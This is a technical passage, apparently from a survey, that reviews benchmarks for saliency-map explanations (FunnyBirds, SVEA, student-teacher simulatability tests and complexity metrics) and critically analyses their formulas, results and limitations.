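*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids the problem of filling in hidden pixels by using computer-rendered cartoon birds. The software can leave out the beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail before it draws the scene, so removing the tail produces an intact picture of a tailless bird rather than a photograph with a grey patch.

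### The birds and the training

FunnyBirds has four kinds of beak, three of eyes, four of feet, nine of tail and six of wings. These parts allow 2,592 combinations, of which 50 were chosen at random as the species. The dataset contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random background objects, lighting and viewpoints. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly, so the task is solvable.

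In half of the training images, the software removes a random number of parts, from none to all five. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) reports that 41% of training images have at least one missing part. A bird without a tail may fit several species, so training treats every species that has all the remaining parts as equally correct. Classifiers therefore learn to handle incomplete birds, and a changed answer in the test should reflect lost evidence rather than an unfamiliar picture. With all five parts removed, accuracy is no better than random guessing, which confirms that the body and background do not reveal the species.

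### From a map to a list of parts

The completeness tests require a list of important parts, but a saliency map gives a score for each pixel. To make the list, Hesse and colleagues add up the scores inside each part, after widening its outline slightly to include the edges. They list a part as important if its sum exceeds a fraction *t* of the total for the whole map. Their illustrations use *t* = 0.02.

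Write Pₙ for the list that the map of image *n* produces. The first protocol, the controlled synthetic data check (CSDC), compares the list with the design of the data set. Because the designers know every species, they can work out each smallest set of parts that identifies a bird. If Sₙᵢ are these sufficient sets, then

CSDC = (1/N) × Σₙ maxᵢ |Pₙ ∩ Sₙᵢ| / |Sₙᵢ|,

the share of the best-matching sufficient set that the map has found. This check skips misclassified images.

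The preservation check (PC) and the deletion check (DC) work as they do in masking tests, but on whole parts:

PC = share of images that keep their original label when only the parts in Pₙ remain

DC = share of images that change their label when the parts in Pₙ are gone.

A map that marked everything would do well on all three, so the benchmark adds a distractibility check (D). The software removes each part and each background object by itself and counts it as unimportant if the class score falls by less than 5%. With Uₙ for the set of unimportant items,

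D = 1 − (1/N) × Σₙ |Pₙ ∩ Uₙ| / |Uₙ|.

The completeness score gives distractibility as much weight as the other three together:

completeness = ½ × [ (CSDC + PC + DC) / 3 + D ].

Hesse and colleagues choose *t* to give the best balance between the two halves of this formula.

### One bird, four checks

In a hypothetical example, a classifier can recognise an invented bird's species from its tail plus either its beak or its wings, but never without the tail. There are three objects in the background. The bird's plain body receives the remaining 15% of the saliency map's total.

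| | Tail | Beak | Feet | Wings | Eyes | Each background object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the map's total | 40% | 20% | 10% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Fall in class score if removed alone | 50% | 20% | 2% | 12% | 1% | 0% |

With a threshold of 5%, the list contains the tail, beak and feet. It includes the sufficient set, tail and beak, so CSDC is 1. The classifier still predicts the species when only the listed parts remain, and predicts a different one when only the wings and eyes remain, so the bird passes PC and DC. Of the five unimportant items (feet, eyes and the three objects), the list includes only the feet, so D is 0.8. The completeness score is ½ × (1 + 0.8) = 0.9.

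Other thresholds give different scores for the same map:

| Threshold | Parts on the list | CSDC | PC | DC | D | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5% | tail, beak, feet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 15% | tail, beak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 30% | tail | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 50% | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

An empty list and a list of every part both score 0.5, so the useful range is about 0.5 to 1. The 15% row also gets a perfect score without the wings, although removing them lowers the class score by 12%. The formulas allow this omission because CSDC requires only one sufficient set of parts, DC is satisfied once the label changes, and D penalises only false entries. The benchmark's description of CSDC, however, calls for all relevant parts.

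### Correctness and contrastivity

FunnyBirds reports two further scores, which use the part sums directly and need no threshold. Correctness measures how well the part sums order the parts by their effect on the class score. To compute it, FunnyBirds removes each part in turn and takes the rank correlation between the resulting drops in the class score and the part sums, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means identical order. In the example, the map ranks the feet above the wings, but the classifier depends far more on the wings. This lowers correctness, although the completeness score at the 15% threshold is still perfect.

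Contrastivity tests whether the map changes with the class it is meant to explain. The test picks two other species that each share two parts with the bird, and the two pairs don't overlap. Each species' map should assign more total importance to the pair that species shares with the bird than the other species' map does. Guessing would score about 0.5. The benchmark's overall score is the average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

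### Results for the 24 combinations

Hesse and colleagues tested six general methods on three networks, which makes 18 of the 24 combinations. These are the completeness scores:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signs ignored | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
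| RISE | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. On the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, it scores barely more than an empty list would.

Two of the remaining combinations use methods made for transformers. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.90, and Rollout, which traces attention through the layers, scored 0.81. The last four are networks with explanations built into their design. BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of the image, scored 0.93. A ResNet-50 without bias terms scored 0.91. A B-cos network, which aligns its weights with the input, scored 0.89. ProtoPNet, which compares patches with examples from the training images, scored 0.75.

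Integrated Gradients does much better here than in Li and colleagues' completeness test, probably because FunnyBirds adds up all the scores in a part, so a wing can count as important even if it contains only scattered, moderately bright pixels. Hesse and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM and RISE miss parts because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. But the network also matters a lot, since Grad-CAM scores 0.91 on VGG16.

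Completeness scores are a poor guide to correctness and contrastivity. On the transformer, RISE has one of the lowest completeness scores but the highest correctness of all 24 combinations, at 0.79. Ignoring the signs of Integrated Gradients on the same model raises completeness from 0.88 to 0.92 but lowers contrastivity from 0.91 to 0.74, probably because negative scores help show which parts belong to other species. The methods are generally weak on correctness. Integrated Gradients, for example, scores 0.59 on ResNet-50, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.18.

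Small differences in the completeness table don't mean much. When Hesse and colleagues trained the transformer a second time, the preservation score for Integrated Gradients changed by 0.11 and the deletion score by 0.10. Together with smaller changes in the other two checks, these changes could shift the completeness score by about 0.05, more than the difference between Integrated Gradients and LIME on that network.

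### Later scores

On ResNet-50, Haddad and colleagues report an overall score of 0.78 for Soft Local Completeness, their method of fitting scores to the classifier's responses to masked images, and 0.63 for Integrated Gradients. It would be natural to assume that the new maps are more complete, but their supplement gives a different picture:

| ResNet-50 | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall |
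|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Local Completeness | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients, Haddad and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients, Hesse and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Soft Local Completeness and Integrated Gradients are level on completeness. Haddad and colleagues credit their method's overall lead mainly to correctness, but nearly all of its lead over Integrated Gradients comes from contrastivity. They report a contrastivity score for Integrated Gradients no better than guessing, whereas Hesse and colleagues had measured 0.98 on the same type of network. It is unclear why the scores differ, but with the earlier one, Integrated Gradients would have come out slightly ahead overall. The FunnyBirds results therefore support Soft Local Completeness less strongly than its first place suggests. On the transformer, Soft Local Completeness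 scored 0.91 for completeness and 0.88 overall, with two rival methods just behind at 0.90 and 0.87.

The most recent results come from *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026). Its variant of Integrated Gradients spreads credit almost evenly at each step unless the gradients clearly single out some pixels. The method scores 0.91 for completeness on ResNet-50, 0.97 on VGG16 and 0.93 on the transformer, an average of 3.4% above the next-best method in the paper's comparison. That comparison omits the version of Integrated Gradients that ignores signs, which had already reached 0.97 on VGG16 and 0.92 on the transformer, so the only clear improvement is on ResNet-50.

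### What the scores depend on

The result depends on how an explanation is converted into a list of parts. For ProtoPNet, Hesse and colleagues drew a box around each matching patch and treated the whole box as highlighted. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, point out that such boxes can cover nearly the whole bird. When they used the network's finer similarity maps instead, CSDC fell from 0.93 to 0.89, the preservation check from 0.91 to 0.84 and the deletion check from 0.93 to 0.89, while distractibility rose from 0.58 to 0.61. The rise in distractibility nearly offset the other changes, as intended, leaving the completeness score at about 0.74 instead of 0.75. Opłatek and colleagues also found a serious error in the published code. Correcting it raised ProtoPNet's correctness from 0.24 to 0.75, which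 would raise its overall score from 0.48 to about 0.69.

Because *t* is set to the value that best balances the two halves of the score, the published figure shows what a method achieves under a favourable reading of its maps. The 5% rule for unimportant parts has a different weakness, which is that a classifier's raw class scores have no natural zero. Adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged but changes what counts as a 5% fall.

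The benchmark also removes parts one at a time to decide which are unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a simplified classifier that handles each part separately, and argue that saliency maps make the same simplification. The assumption fails when evidence is redundant. For the dog classifier that needs either a head or a tail, removing one part alone changes nothing, so both parts count as unimportant. A map must mark both to pass the deletion check but loses distractibility points for each, so no map can get full marks. Redundancy may be common in FunnyBirds, since the tails and wings alone allow 54 combinations for 50 species.

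CSDC assumes that the classifier uses whichever sufficient set of parts an explanation identifies. A classifier with near-perfect accuracy must use some sufficient set, but an explanation gets full credit for identifying any such set, even one the classifier ignores. The preservation and deletion checks partly guard against this error because they run the classifier.

The birds are cartoons with five clearly separated parts. Hesse and colleagues found that more realistic backgrounds and textures hardly changed the results, but they still recommend using the benchmark alongside tests on natural images. Nearly all their classifiers ignored the background objects, so the scores are little help in judging how well an explanation method works on a classifier that relies on the background, such as one that recognises huskies by the snow.

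### Are parts closer to human understanding?

Hesse and colleagues argue that people think in concepts such as "curved beak" rather than in pixels, so an automatic test that scores parts comes closer to human comprehension. Haddad and colleagues repeat the claim. The claim is plausible, but neither paper tested it by showing saliency maps to people, and the only human data in the original study came from the expert who named the birds.

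Users also never see the list of parts. Software produces it by adding up the scores within exact outlines and applying a well-chosen threshold, while a person looks at a coloured overlay and has to guess whether a faint glow on the wing counts. Two maps could produce the same list and differ greatly in how easy they are to read. Hesse and colleagues left compactness out of the benchmark because they doubted that anyone could assess it across different types of explanation without human participants.

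The claim has some indirect support. In a separate analysis of ProtoPNet, Hesse and colleagues checked 1,000 patches that the network had matched to training examples, and only 510 touched the same kind of part as their match. An earlier human study had also concluded that ProtoPNet's similarities often make little sense to people. But this agreement concerns matched patches, not the completeness of saliency maps. *ConEx* more cautiously treats FunnyBirds as a test of faithfulness and evaluates human interpretability separately.

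### Familiar deletions in ordinary photographs

An ImageNet photograph can't be redrawn without one object part, such as a dog's tail. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) instead divide each photograph into 16 equal patches and remove those. To make a trained classifier familiar with missing patches, they continue its training on ImageNet with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. The blank's position doesn't depend on the photograph's content, so the blank can't reveal the class, unlike the masks in ROAR, which could. The same retrained classifier can be used to test every attribution method.

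The test then blanks each patch in turn and compares two rankings, the falls in the class score and the sums of the map's scores in each patch. With *r* for the rank correlation, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is

IDSDS = (1/N) × Σₙ r( patch sums, falls in class score ).

Retraining did not noticeably damage ResNet-50, whose accuracy on whole photographs went from 76.12% to 76.92%. When each photograph was missing the patch whose removal did the most harm, accuracy rose from 41.94% to 53.97%. The ranking of attribution methods was nearly the same for black, random and blurred fills, with correlations of 0.96 or more with the standard ranking, whereas Picard and colleagues found ordinary deletion scores unstable.

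The table compares scores on ResNet-50 before and after the extra training. The uniform version of Integrated Gradients uses a different baseline from the standard black one.

| Method | Unfamiliar deletions | Familiar deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.056 | 0.070 |

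Grad-CAM leads only when the blanks are unfamiliar, so part of its advantage in ordinary masking tests may come from how strange the masked images look. Even the best of these scores is low. BagNet, which processes patches largely independently, reached 0.797, but a test that removes single patches suits such a network particularly well.

Because of the extra training, the test uses a slightly different classifier from the original. The two versions of ResNet-50 differed by 0.049 on average in the probability they assigned to the correct class, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG16. Hesse and colleagues also acknowledge that the test cannot measure a map's detail within a patch or the effect of removing several patches together.

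This follow-up measures correctness rather than completeness. It has no list of important patches to check and no known sufficient sets. A preservation check would have to blank out most of the 16 patches at once, but the classifiers were retrained on photographs with at most one patch missing.

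## Testing both criteria with a simple second classifier: SVEA

FunnyBirds has a score for completeness but none for understandability. *SVEA* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and Plataniotis, 2021), short for Small-scale Visual Explanation Analysis, describes a benchmark meant to cover both with a single number. The benchmark gives a second, much simpler classifier only the part of the input that a saliency map highlights. If the simple classifier can then do the original classifier's job, the reasoning goes, the map must have highlighted the right evidence in a usable form.

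### The signals and the network

The inputs in SVEA are short signals from MNIST-1D, a miniature counterpart to the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Greydanus (2020) designed the dataset in *Scaling down Deep Learning* so that researchers could run in minutes experiments that normally need a lot of computing. Each signal is a row of 40 numbers made from one of ten 12-point templates, which look roughly like the digits 0 to 9 when plotted. The software adds 36 to 60 points of padding to the template, moves the pattern to a random position, rescales it, adds noise and a slope, and shrinks the result to 40 points. The dataset has 4,000 training signals and 1,000 test signals.

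The random position makes the task hard for a linear classifier, which gives each of the 40 positions a fixed weight and so cannot recognise the same pattern in different places. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole signal. Greydanus reports an accuracy of 32% for a linear classifier, 94% for a convolutional network and 96% for a human expert.

The saliency maps explain a small convolutional network with 13,960 parameters. It classifies the digit correctly for 87.7% of the test signals and most often confuses 4 with 9.

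### From a map to an accuracy

SVEA's main test, the ROE Understandability Test (ROE stands for "region of explanation"), has four steps:

1. Compute a map of the network's top prediction for every signal.
2. Find the highest score in the map and cut out the 12 points of the signal around it. If the peak is close to either end, take the first or last 12 points instead.
3. Train a linear classifier to name the digit from the training windows alone.
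4. Measure its accuracy on the test windows.

Write γ for the trained linear classifier, wᵢ for the window from test signal *i*, yᵢ for the true digit and *N* for the number of test signals. The attribution method's score is then

R = (100 / N) × (number of test signals with γ(wᵢ) = yᵢ).

(The published formula has ≠ in place of =, which would give the error rate, but the text and the results treat the score as an accuracy.)

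The linear classifier has 12 weights and a constant for each of the ten digits, 130 parameters in total. It therefore has no information about where in the signal a window came from. The random position is then no longer an obstacle, provided that the window lands on the same part of the pattern each time.

### Results

The linear classifier labels 29.7% of the raw signals correctly. The table shows its accuracy on the windows from eight attribution methods, along with three other measures. XGrad-CAM and Score-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM. SISE comes from the same research group as the benchmark. It masks the input as RISE does, but takes its masks from patterns inside the network instead of drawing them at random.

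| Method | Linear classifier | Drop% (lower is better) | Increase% | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 66.4 | 7.64 | 41.0 | 88.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 65.1 | 9.85 | 40.4 | 87.8 |
| SISE | 61.5 | 12.19 | 38.5 | 86.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 59.0 | 17.81 | 33.9 | 82.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.6 | 26.18 | 36.4 | 70.9 |
| Score-CAM | 42.1 | 27.03 | 28.9 | 73.4 |
| XGrad-CAM | 39.3 | 24.69 | 37.7 | 72.0 |
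| Plain gradient | 32.7 | 29.54 | 29.6 | 72.7 |

The windows from every method beat the raw signals, but the plain gradient's windows do so by only three points. RISE leads Integrated Gradients by 13 test signals out of 1,000, and the table gives no margins of error, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

Sattarzadeh and colleagues attribute the poor results of the plain gradient and Grad-CAM partly to saturation, the effect that left the gradient map blank in the head-or-tail example. This is plausible for the plain gradient but less so for Grad-CAM. The network's last convolutional layer feeds directly into the class scores, so the gradient of a score at that layer is a fixed set of weights and cannot saturate, unless the software computes the gradient of the probabilities instead. Grad-CAM may do poorly because it averages those weights over all 40 positions.

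The linear classifier's ranking is closer to the one from Drop% (rank correlation of about 0.93 over the eight methods) than to the one from Increase% (about 0.79). Every measure ranks the top three methods in the same order, and most of the disagreement is among the lower-ranked methods. For instance, XGrad-CAM is seventh with the linear classifier but fourth on Increase%.

Sattarzadeh and colleagues take the high correlation as support for their test, and attribute the differences to the test's sensitivity to a wider range of properties. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because their versions of Drop% and Increase% also keep the 12-point window and mask everything else. All the measures in the table depend on where each map peaks, so they would probably agree even if the rest of the maps were worthless. Drop% does add evidence, because it runs the original network. When that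 network is given only the RISE windows, its confidence falls by just 7.64% on average, which is direct evidence that the windows contain what it uses.

### The four properties

Sattarzadeh and colleagues say that a high score verifies soundness, completeness, contextfulness and actionability, four of the usability properties in Sokol and Flach's list. The test is somewhat related to each property but measures none directly.

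Sokol and Flach define soundness as truth to the underlying model, and suggest measuring it by comparing the model's outputs with those of the explanation. SVEA instead compares the linear classifier's answers with the true digits, and high accuracy is meant to show that the maps capture how the network tells the digits apart. But the network gets 123 of the 1,000 test signals wrong, so a linear classifier that copied it perfectly would score only 87.7%. If the network mistakes a 4 for a 9 because of a bump in the noise, an accurate map marks the bump. The window then contains mostly noise, and the linear classifier probably fails to answer "4", which lowers the score even though the map is right about the network.

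The reverse error is more serious. A program that ignored the network and searched each signal for something shaped like a digit would produce well-placed windows and probably score highly, although it would explain nothing about the network. The table doesn't include such a program as a control. Training and scoring the linear classifier on the network's predictions would make the test more relevant to soundness with no extra work, but it would not fully solve this problem, because those predictions are usually the true digits.

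SVEA has a stronger claim to testing completeness. In Sokol and Flach's sense, a complete explanation generalises to similar cases, and SVEA requires one set of 130 parameters to work for windows from all the signals. A method that marked a different kind of evidence each time would therefore do badly. However, the test only shows that a rule the linear classifier learned from 4,000 labelled windows generalises. It never checks whether the explanation of one signal holds for another.

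The score is even less informative about the other kinds of completeness. Additive completeness does not affect the score, because rescaling a map does not move its peak. The test also cannot detect missing evidence. If the network relied on two separate parts of a signal and the map left one out, a window around the other might still be enough for the linear classifier.

**Contextfulness.** Sokol and Flach use this word for framing an explanation so that users know its limits, for example by stating the conditions under which it holds. SVEA proposes that the windows the linear classifier gets wrong point to unreliable explanations. In a supplement, Sattarzadeh and colleagues also retrained a convolutional network on the same windows, and the results, in the last column of the table, cast doubt on this proposal. With RISE, the linear classifier gets 336 test windows wrong and the retrained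 network only 115. At least 221 of the 336 suspect windows, or about two thirds, therefore contain enough information to identify the digit. A user who followed the linear classifier's warnings would mostly reject usable windows.

An actionable explanation tells people what they could do to get a different result, such as paying back a loan before applying for another. Sattarzadeh and colleagues suggest that the linear classifier's weights might provide this guidance. But the weights describe how to change the linear classifier's answer, while the user wants to change the network's decision.

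### A linear classifier in place of a person

The claim about understandability rests on the idea that a map is understandable if it lets an easily interpreted model do the task. A linear classifier is easy for people to interpret, but a map that helps it do the task may not help people do the same. Greydanus's figures suggest that very different things make the task hard for each. The human expert read the raw signals with 96% accuracy, so a person hardly needs the windows that raise the linear classifier from 29.7% to 66.4%. When Greydanus shuffled the 40 positions in the same way for every signal, the expert's accuracy dropped to about 30%, while the linear classifier's stayed at 32%. People recognise the shape of the curve, whereas a linear classifier ignores which points are next to each other.

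The linear classifier is particularly vulnerable to misalignment. For example, digit A might have a tall bump followed by a short one, and digit B the reverse. In five-point windows that start at the first bump, the values are 3, 0, 1, 0, 0 for A and 1, 0, 3, 0, 0 for B. A linear classifier can tell them apart by labeling a window A whenever the first number is larger than the third. If the window for an A starts two points earlier, its values are 0, 0, 3, 0, 1. Both bumps are still there and a person would still see an A, but the classifier labels it B.

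This probably explains much of the plain gradient's low score. A retrained convolutional network, which tolerates shifts, reaches 72.7% accuracy on the plain gradient's windows, while the linear classifier reaches only 32.7%. Most of the windows evidently contain useful evidence, but at varying positions. The gap between RISE and the plain gradient is 34 points with the linear classifier and 16 with the retrained network, so about half of the larger gap seems to reflect the linear classifier's weakness. Sattarzadeh and colleagues present the wider spread as an advantage, since retraining a convolutional network separates the methods less clearly. But a wide spread is useful only if it reflects differences in the explanations, and some of this one comes from how consistently each method's peak falls on the same part of a digit.

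Users would also see the whole map, but the test uses only the position of its highest point. A map with one clean bump and a map with 40 jagged values get the same score if their peaks are in the same place, although most people would find the first much easier to read.

### The window

The 12-point window suits these data unusually well. After padding and shrinking, a 12-point template covers roughly 7 to 10 of the final 40 points, so a well-placed window holds the whole digit with a little room to spare. With photographs, nobody knows in advance how large the evidence is or whether it lies in one piece. Even with these data, a method can miss part of a digit by peaking at its edge. If the peak is on the last point of a 10-point pattern, the window includes only about seven of the ten.

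The published formula centres the window on the peak only if the peak lies between positions 13 and 27. Otherwise, it selects the first or last 12 points of the signal. A peak at position 13 gives roughly points 7 to 18, but a peak at position 12 gives points 1 to 12, so moving the peak by one point moves the window by about six. A peak at position 28 gives points 29 to 40, which do not include the peak. The 40 possible peaks produce only 17 different windows. The software may handle the ends more sensibly, but if it follows the formula, part of each method's score depends on an arbitrary boundary.

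### Low cost and the limits of small signals

SVEA requires little computation. Training the linear classifier takes 17.9 seconds on average without a graphics processor, and the network takes up 77 kilobytes. Remove and Retrain, by contrast, requires training large networks many times. A student with a laptop can repeat the whole SVEA comparison in minutes, so it would be easy to add controls that the published table lacks, such as windows placed at random, windows from a program that only looks for digit shapes, and repeated runs to estimate the margin of error.

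Sattarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking may not hold for larger problems. They expect Grad-CAM and related methods to produce blurrier maps in deep networks, RISE to spread importance over the whole input when there are many pixels, and gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, to produce very sparse maps on images. They also note that SVEA cannot measure how slow a method becomes on photographs, which matters for RISE, which ranked first here.

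The tests on pictures support some of this caution. On FunnyBirds, RISE had a lower completeness score than Grad-CAM with all three networks, whereas in SVEA it beats Grad-CAM by almost 19 points. One likely reason is that the network in SVEA keeps all 40 positions up to its last convolutional layer and the random masks have only 40 points to cover, so the coarseness that seems to hurt both methods on small bird parts is hardly a problem. Integrated Gradients does well on both benchmarks but did poorly in Remove and Retrain. SVEA is therefore better suited to checking that a new method works at all than to choosing a method for photographs.

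### Teaching a student to imitate the classifier

Few later papers, if any, seem to have used or criticised SVEA. Teaching a second model from explanations has had more attention, mostly in research on text. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) call the original model the teacher and the second model the student. Unlike SVEA's second classifier, the student learns to predict the teacher's answers instead of the true labels, and it sees explanations only during training. It is tested on new inputs without any highlighting.

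They compare this with applying to a graduate school. An applicant can study past applications and their outcomes to work out what the admissions committee wants. If the committee also explains its past decisions, the applicant should become better at predicting future ones, and the improvement measures how useful the explanations were. With *A* for the share of new inputs on which student and teacher agree,

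value of the explanations = A(student trained with them) − A(student trained without them).

Hiding the explanations during the test keeps them from giving away the teacher's answer. For example, an explanation could highlight the first words of a film review when the teacher's answer is "positive" and the next few words when it is "negative". Anyone who saw the highlighting would know the answer without learning how the teacher reached it. Pruthi and colleagues point out that Remove and Retrain has this weakness because it uses explanations at test time. SVEA also uses them at test time, so a method could exploit it by choosing whichever of the 17 windows the linear classifier is most likely to classify as the digit the network predicted.

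In their main experiment, the teacher was a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.5% accuracy. Each attribution method highlighted 10% of the words. Some students learned to concentrate on the highlighted words, and others learned, as a second task, to predict which words the teacher's explanation would highlight. The table gives the percentage agreement with the teacher for one student of each kind. BERT is a pretrained language model, and the LSTM is an older and simpler network. "Attention" means the weights the teacher itself gives to words.

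| Highlighting during training | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 71.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 75.8 |
| Trivial explanation | 82.8 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 77.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 78.1 |

For the BERT student, the results are as expected. Attention and Integrated Gradients raise agreement, random words do not, and the trivial explanation lowers it. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations do not outperform the control and that their framework resists this kind of gaming. The LSTM results contradict the first claim. The trivial explanation raises agreement by more than six points, slightly more than LIME does, and even random words raise it by almost five. Most of the gain for this student may therefore come from training on a second task, whatever the task is. With 8,000 reviews,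 the trivial explanation's advantage over no highlighting shrinks to 0.6 points.

The choice of student also affects the ranking of attribution methods. Across all pairs of students and training schemes, the average rank correlation was 0.52. Pruthi and colleagues describe this as high agreement, but they still recommend averaging over several kinds of student. SVEA uses only a linear classifier, and its supplement shows how much the results change with a different student.

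The methods had differed when the student was a model, but showed no statistically significant differences when people took its place. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with highlighted words and then guessed the explained model's answers for 20 reviews without highlighting. Their average accuracy was 69% after attention explanations, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlighting. With ten people per group, the study could have missed a real effect, but it doesn't support the idea that explanations that help a student model learn also help people.

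*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) applies the student-teacher test to photographs. The teacher is a vision transformer with 89% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The students learn from 2,250, 4,500 or 9,000 of these pictures, and the explanations mark patches instead of pixels. The paper also trains an explanation method to be good at teaching, so this method needs checking on other tests too. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) extends the student-teacher test to translation.

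An explanation that helps at test time may not be good to learn from. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared two ways of scoring explanations of a language model's answers. In one, a judge sees the explanation and immediately predicts what the model will answer to an altered question. In the other, a student trains on explanations, as in Pruthi and colleagues' design. For explanations that used a template to put attribution scores into words, the two ways of scoring correlated weakly or even negatively. SVEA's linear classifier trains on highlighted windows but also needs them at test time, so a good result doesn't guarantee that the maps would teach a student to predict the network's output without them.

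### Removing the student

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, object that any trained student mixes the quality of the explanation with the student's own ability. A powerful student can find patterns in the training data that the explanation never mentioned, and two explanations may change places when the student changes. Their alternative trains nothing. It works on tables of data, where each column is a feature such as age or income, and turns an explanation into one curve *c* per feature that gives the effect of each possible value. The prediction for a new case is the sum of the readings,

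g(x) = a + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ),

where *a* is a constant that sets the average level. The score is the share of the variation in the model's outputs on new cases that *g* reproduces. On 13 real data sets, it averaged 0.80 for SHAP and 0.54 for LIME, and fell below zero for both when the curves' values were shuffled.

A student can raise an explanation's score with even a little fitting. When Selbæk and Hammer let the software choose a multiplier for each curve, LIME's score rose from 0.54 to 0.76, while SHAP's rose by only about 0.03. LIME's curves had roughly the right shapes but the wrong sizes, and even this simple training hid much of that fault. They also ran a control with no explanation, taking the curves directly from the model's average output at each feature value. With multipliers, it scored 0.78, against 0.82 for SHAP. Most of the score was thus available without an explanation,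 and a similar control might show whether the same is true of SVEA.

Selbæk and Hammer also warn against a test that predicts the output for a new case by adding up the SHAP scores of each similar known case and averaging the totals. Additive completeness requires SHAP scores to sum to the output minus its average, so this amounts to averaging the known outputs. Invented scores with the same totals would give the same prediction, so the test would not assess how the explanation divides each total among the features.

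They score each explanation against both the true outcomes and the model's outputs, and report the two results separately. SVEA reports only the first. They are also more cautious about what such a test measures. They think it shows whether an explanation is informative, but that finding out whether it is understandable requires testing it with people. The method does not carry over directly to saliency maps, because it needs features that mean the same thing in every case, as age does. The pixel in the top left corner may show sky in one photograph and fur in the next.

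## Understandability scored automatically

Testing whether people understand a saliency map takes time and money, and the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues showed that few researchers do it. Researchers commonly use scores that a computer can calculate without human participants instead. The simplest of these scores require only the map.

### Entropy, sparseness and file size

Entropy measures how widely a map spreads its importance. To compute it, take the size of each pixel's score, ignoring the sign, and divide by the total, so that the shares pᵢ add up to one. The entropy is then

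H = −Σᵢ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ,

and a lower value counts as simpler. Sparseness uses the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If a₁ to aₙ are the sizes of the scores from smallest to largest,

G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) × aᵢ / (n × Σᵢ aᵢ).

This is 0 when every pixel has the same score and close to 1 when a single pixel has everything, so here a higher value counts as simpler. A grid of 16 cells gives these results:

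| Map | Entropy | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all 16 cells | 4 bits | 0 |
| Spread evenly over four cells | 2 bits | 0.75 |
| All on one cell | 0 bits | 0.94 |

The map with one bright cell scores best on both measures even if the classifier ignores that cell, because neither formula uses the classifier. A bad simple map can therefore score as well as a good one.

The measures can also differ from human judgment. Suppose one cell holds half of the total and the other 15 share the rest equally. That cell is 15 times as bright as any other, so most viewers would see a single spot. But the entropy is nearly 3 bits, which is worse than for four equally bright cells, because the contributions of the faint cells add up. The saliency map of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph can have far more faint pixels, and its entropy can reach 15.6 bits.

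Entropy and sparseness do not depend on where the bright cells are. Four cells in a row and four scattered cells both have an entropy of 2 bits. Compressed file size does depend on position, because compression exploits regular patterns. A very simple compressor might read the grid line by line and record only the lengths of the bright and dark runs. It would record two runs if the top row is bright (four bright cells, then 12 dark ones) and seven if the bright cells lie on the diagonal. Real formats are more elaborate, and file size also depends on the format and its settings. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) compared file size with how useful maps were to people. Most complexity measures have been tested less than this.

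### Understandability as complexity in LATEC

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) present LATEC, a large benchmark that applies 20 metrics to 17 explanation methods. They name three criteria for trusting a method: faithfulness, robustness to small changes, and the understandability of its explanations. They measure understandability with three complexity metrics: entropy, sparseness and effective complexity, which counts the pixels whose scores exceed a small threshold. These metrics are supposed to show whether the explanation is "concise and understandable".

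The three metrics agree closely. On a ResNet-50, the ranks they gave to a method had an average standard deviation of 0.43, compared with 3.35 for the faithfulness metrics. In all the image tests, the three metrics' ranks for each of the 17 methods varied significantly less than random ranks would.

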